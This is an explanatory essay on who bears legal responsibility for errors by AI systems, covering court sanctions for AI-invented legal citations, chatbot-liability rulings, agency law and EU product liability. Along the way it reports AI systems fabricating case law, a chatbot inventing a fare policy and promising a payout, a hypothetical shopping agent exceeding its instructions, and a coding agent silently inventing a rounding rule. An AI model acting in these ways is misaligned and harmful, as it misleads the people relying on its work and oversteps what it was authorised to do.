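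The overcharged customers' easiest route is a contract claim, since they only have to show that they were billed more than the agreed price. Suing Ben for negligence would be much harder, because courts in many countries seldom allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. He probably doesn't answer to a professional body, since most countries let anyone write software for a living. Lawyers answer to professional bodies and to the courts, which often publish their reasons, so law has the best records of any profession on who answers for AI errors.

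### What a lawyer's signature means

In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (2026), the New York trial judge Linda Kevins had to decide whom to punish for a bad brief. The owners of a house that collapsed during construction had sued the architect. In November 2025 a junior lawyer for the architect filed a brief that cited two cases that don't exist, quoted from one of them, and relied on two real cases for points they don't support. She had copied much of it from another lawyer's brief in an unrelated dispute, where the judge had already condemned the use of non-existent cases.

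She denied using AI and said she had found the other brief on Westlaw, a legal research service. Kevins doubted this but decided it made no difference, because a lawyer may not cite invented cases wherever they come from. She quoted a New York City bar opinion that a lawyer's signature on a brief is "a commitment to take responsibility for the contentions in the brief", not a claim of authorship. Ben's approval is the same kind of commitment.

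The signer's duty is to make a reasonable inquiry, which is less strict than being responsible for every defect in the signed work. An invented case is very strong evidence that nobody made that inquiry, since anyone who looked the case up would have found nothing. A rounding fault is much weaker evidence of neglect, because a reader can miss it even after two hours of careful reading.

### The supervisor and the firm

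The junior lawyer's supervisor told the court that nothing in his level of review had suggested a problem. He also said he didn't "really know how to use any AI stuff", although he thought the firm had recently acquired an AI version of Westlaw. Kevins found that he could not properly supervise someone's use of a tool he didn't know how to use. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, calls his remark "perhaps" a misplaced excuse.

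Under New York's rules, supervisors are responsible for a colleague's violation if they ordered or approved it, or if they knew or should have known about it in time to prevent the harm. How closely they must supervise depends on the colleague's experience, the amount of work and the likelihood of trouble. Kevins's point about AI skills is open to question, because she never established how the junior lawyer had used AI, and looking up four cases takes no knowledge of AI. Her other ground, the supervisor's conduct after the other side exposed the errors, is stronger. The supervisor and a senior colleague helped revise a letter to the court that apologised for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that any case was invented.

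Kevins fined the junior lawyer and the supervisor $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs. The junior lawyer had been qualified for only 14 months, which Kevins considered but did not accept as an excuse. The firm had rules on AI in its handbook, but they didn't cover copying from a brief that someone else might have written with AI.

Kevins attached a chart of similar cases to her decision. In several of them, the court divided the penalties by role:

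| Case | Drafter | Others | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cassata* | $1,000 | Supervisor: $1,000 | $8,000 in legal costs |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | $3,000 | Signer: $1,000. Local sponsor: $1,000 | None listed |
| *Mattox* | $3,000 | Managing partner: $1,000. Referring lawyer, who neither drafted nor signed: $2,000 | $23,423.90 in legal costs, between two firms |
| *Dehghani v. Castro* | Signer told to report the drafter to a disciplinary body | Signer: $1,500 | None listed |

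In the last case, the court fined the signer even though he had paid an outside company to draft the brief. Drafters usually receive the heaviest penalties, but the people who relied on them are usually penalized too. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas called on every lawyer named in the signature blocks to answer.

Courts can also find a breach without imposing a fine. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. Only two received sanctions, of $3,000, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was local counsel, who represents a client alongside lawyers from outside the court's area. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. The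 work should not have gone out under his name unchecked, but he had little time and was honest about it. His position is close to Ben's, and a finding of breach without a fine seems right for both of them.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania made a similar distinction in January 2026, after it found eight faulty authorities in a motion. One lawyer had not checked a junior's AI-assisted draft, and a local colleague had signed and filed it. The court ordered the first to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the second to share his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

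Courts are less consistent about firms. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in July 2026 that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal or an AI program. It also cited a rule that makes firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' violations and demanded a sworn account of the firm's AI policies, according to LexBlog's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). In November it fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). He is the lawyer in Brinsa's account who removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate law.

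### How common these cases are

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It had 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The list grew by an average of five decisions a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

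Of the list's 2,184 entries, 1,492 are American, and of those, 885 concern people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment, so the total of 2,184 is not a count of lawyers whom courts have punished. The median payment, including both fines and legal costs, was $3,000. The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs there are or how many errors pass unnoticed, so the list can't be used to estimate how often those briefs contain such errors.

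Hiring a professional doesn't always protect a client. The largest American payment involving lawyers was $110,204.38, in a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The court sanctioned the client as well as the lawyers, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

What people do after a defect is discovered often affects the penalty. One federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In Kevins's chart, a Connecticut lawyer who promptly admitted the error paid $500, while a New Jersey lawyer who admitted it only when the court demanded an explanation paid $6,000. The cases differ in other ways, so they don't show how much an admission reduces the penalty, but they give Ben a reason to report a defect as soon as he learns of it.

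Professional bodies can also order lawyers to pay costs. In June 2026 the tribunal of Ontario's Law Society ordered a lawyer who had used invented citations to pay the society $31,150. An expert said no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered more, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Federal appeals courts also discipline the lawyers who appear before them. The Fourth Circuit (2026) publicly disciplined a lawyer in March, ten months after deciding the appeal in which the lawyer cited non-existent cases.

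Most of these payments do not compensate the client whose brief was bad. A Utah court made one lawyer refund the client's fees. Clients who want more usually have to sue for malpractice, or professional negligence, and show that a sound brief would have got them a better result.

### When the company answers for its AI

Companies have tried to treat their AI systems as separate parties. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him, falsely, that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation, which is a false statement made without reasonable care. The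 tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website less than another.

A Munich court went further in June 2026. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results, and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Google both makes and deploys this system, so the ruling doesn't settle how a company should share the loss with a separate provider. The ruling also concerns members of the public, who never agreed to review anything, whereas Ana's company agreed to check its agent's output when it accepted the provider's terms.

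The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. A user asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and he sued the provider. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because an AI system cannot express a company's intentions unless the company has authorised it to. The court also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. It found no fault because the provider had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

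The decisions conflict less than they seem to. Air Canada used the chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, so the customer could reasonably believe the answer. In the Hangzhou case, nobody could reasonably think that the provider had decided to pay 100,000 yuan if its chatbot was wrong about the location of a campus. The courts do disagree about the effect of warnings, which helped the provider in Hangzhou but not Google in Munich.

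Some disputes never reach a court. According to a news report that Willison quotes, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to give the Australian government a partial refund for a 440,000-dollar report that contained several errors, after admitting that it had used generative AI to help produce it. The government had paid for a sound report and could complain to Deloitte without knowing which employee or system had made the errors.

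### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Lawyers use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in an essay that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would be liable for errors in summaries it hired people to write, and would have to honour a contract signed by its human representative. If using AI let it escape both duties, it would have a reason to replace careful workers with AI that makes more mistakes.

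This argument is persuasive when applied to companies. Ana's employer chose the agent, decided how much to review its work and kept the savings, and the employer's customers had no say in any of that.

But the analogy is imperfect, because an employer generally answers for an employee's negligence only if the employee was negligent, and an AI system can't be negligent in law when it has no legal duty to be careful. A court could instead judge the work as if a person had done it. The work would then fall short of the standard, because a competent developer would not invent a rounding rule without telling anyone.

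A more serious objection is that people who use an AI agent at home may be liable for decisions they can't control. Suppose you ask a shopping agent to buy a $200 chair and it orders a $2,000 sofa. If it is legally your agent, you may owe the shop $2,000, although you had no way to inspect or correct how it makes decisions. You could hold a human assistant responsible for ignoring your instructions, but you can't do that with an AI system. Schneier recognizes this problem and asks whether Visa, which is building purchasing agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. The argument is strongest when the deployer is a business. A consumer usually has less control over the risk than the provider does, so the provider should bear more of the loss.

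### When the provider must pay

Product liability is the rule most likely to hold a provider responsible to an injured person with whom it has no contract. The European Union's 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on the customer's computer or over the internet. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. The 1985 law continues to cover earlier products.

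The injured person must show a defect, a harm and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. The Directive makes the defect and the link easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows to be likely. Makers remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under their control. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity.

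The Directive would still not help the overcharged customers, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as a wrong bill. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It also wouldn't have covered Deloitte's report, because it doesn't treat information as a product. It matters far more for an agent that writes the control software for a radiation machine, or one that erases a family's photographs.

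### Dividing a $12,000 loss

If the company still has the $12,000 it overcharged, a refund returns money that was never the company's, so there is little loss for the provider to share. Suppose instead that the faulty module sent the $12,000 to the wrong account and nobody can get it back. The customers sue in a jurisdiction that allows such claims, and the court finds the company 80 percent at fault and the provider 20 percent.

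| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Most that customers can collect from the company | $9,600 | $12,000 |
| Most that they can collect from the provider | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Total they can collect | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| What they lose if the provider is bankrupt | $2,400 | Nothing |

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, customers may collect the full amount from either party, though not twice. A party that paid more than its share can then usually claim the excess from the other, so a company that paid the full $12,000 could claim the provider's $2,400 share. If the provider is bankrupt, the company bears that loss instead of the customers.

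Joint and several liability protects victims but can be harsh on a party with a small share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim and one defendant are each 1 percent at fault and a second defendant is 98 percent at fault. The victim could collect $99,000 from the defendant who is 1 percent at fault. Some American states therefore apply the rule only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50 or 51 percent. Under such a threshold, customers in the billing case could collect all $12,000 from the company but only $2,400 from the provider.

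Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, partly because they found that mock jurors sometimes moved the AI's share of the fault to its user or the victim. If the user had no money, the victim could then collect the user's share from the provider. The proposal wouldn't help when jurors moved the fault to the victim, because a victim's own share reduces the compensation with or without joint and several liability.

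Colorado's 2026 law replacing its earlier AI Act includes a rule specifically for AI, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as dividing fault between developers and deployers. The rule applies only to lawsuits under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. If a lender used a credit-scoring system that discriminated against an applicant, a court would have to compare the lender's fault with the developer's. The rule wouldn't apply to Ana's billing module, because a rounding error that overcharges everyone isn't discrimination.

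### What a disclaimer can and can't shift

The contract between the company and the provider can override a court's division of fault between them. Suppose the provider's terms cap its liability to the company at $500. If the company pays the customers $12,000, it can recover $500 instead of $2,400, so it loses $11,500. If the terms also require the company to reimburse the provider for customers' claims, as some coding tools' terms do, the company may end up paying for everything. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce such terms in extreme cases, such as fraud, but they will usually enforce an ordinary cap that a company freely agreed to.

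The customers never agreed to these terms, so the $500 cap doesn't reduce any claim the law gives them against the provider. If they have such a claim, they can collect $2,400 from the provider under several liability or $12,000 under joint and several liability. The provider would then seek reimbursement from the company. If the provider has no money, the customers can't rely on the company's promise to reimburse it, because the company made that promise to the provider.

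The company might try a disclaimer of its own, such as "AI prepares our bills, which may contain errors". This would warn customers to check their bills, but they still wouldn't have to pay $1.50 more than the agreed price. Consumer law in the EU and the UK also lets courts disregard unfair terms. For the harms it covers, the Product Liability Directive goes further and forbids companies to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract.

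Disclaimers therefore work mainly between businesses, so Carla's company should read the provider's liability cap before it buys the agent. If the provider will pay only $500 of a $12,000 loss, the company can negotiate a higher cap, buy insurance for the rest, or spend $150 on the 100 minutes missing from Ben's review.
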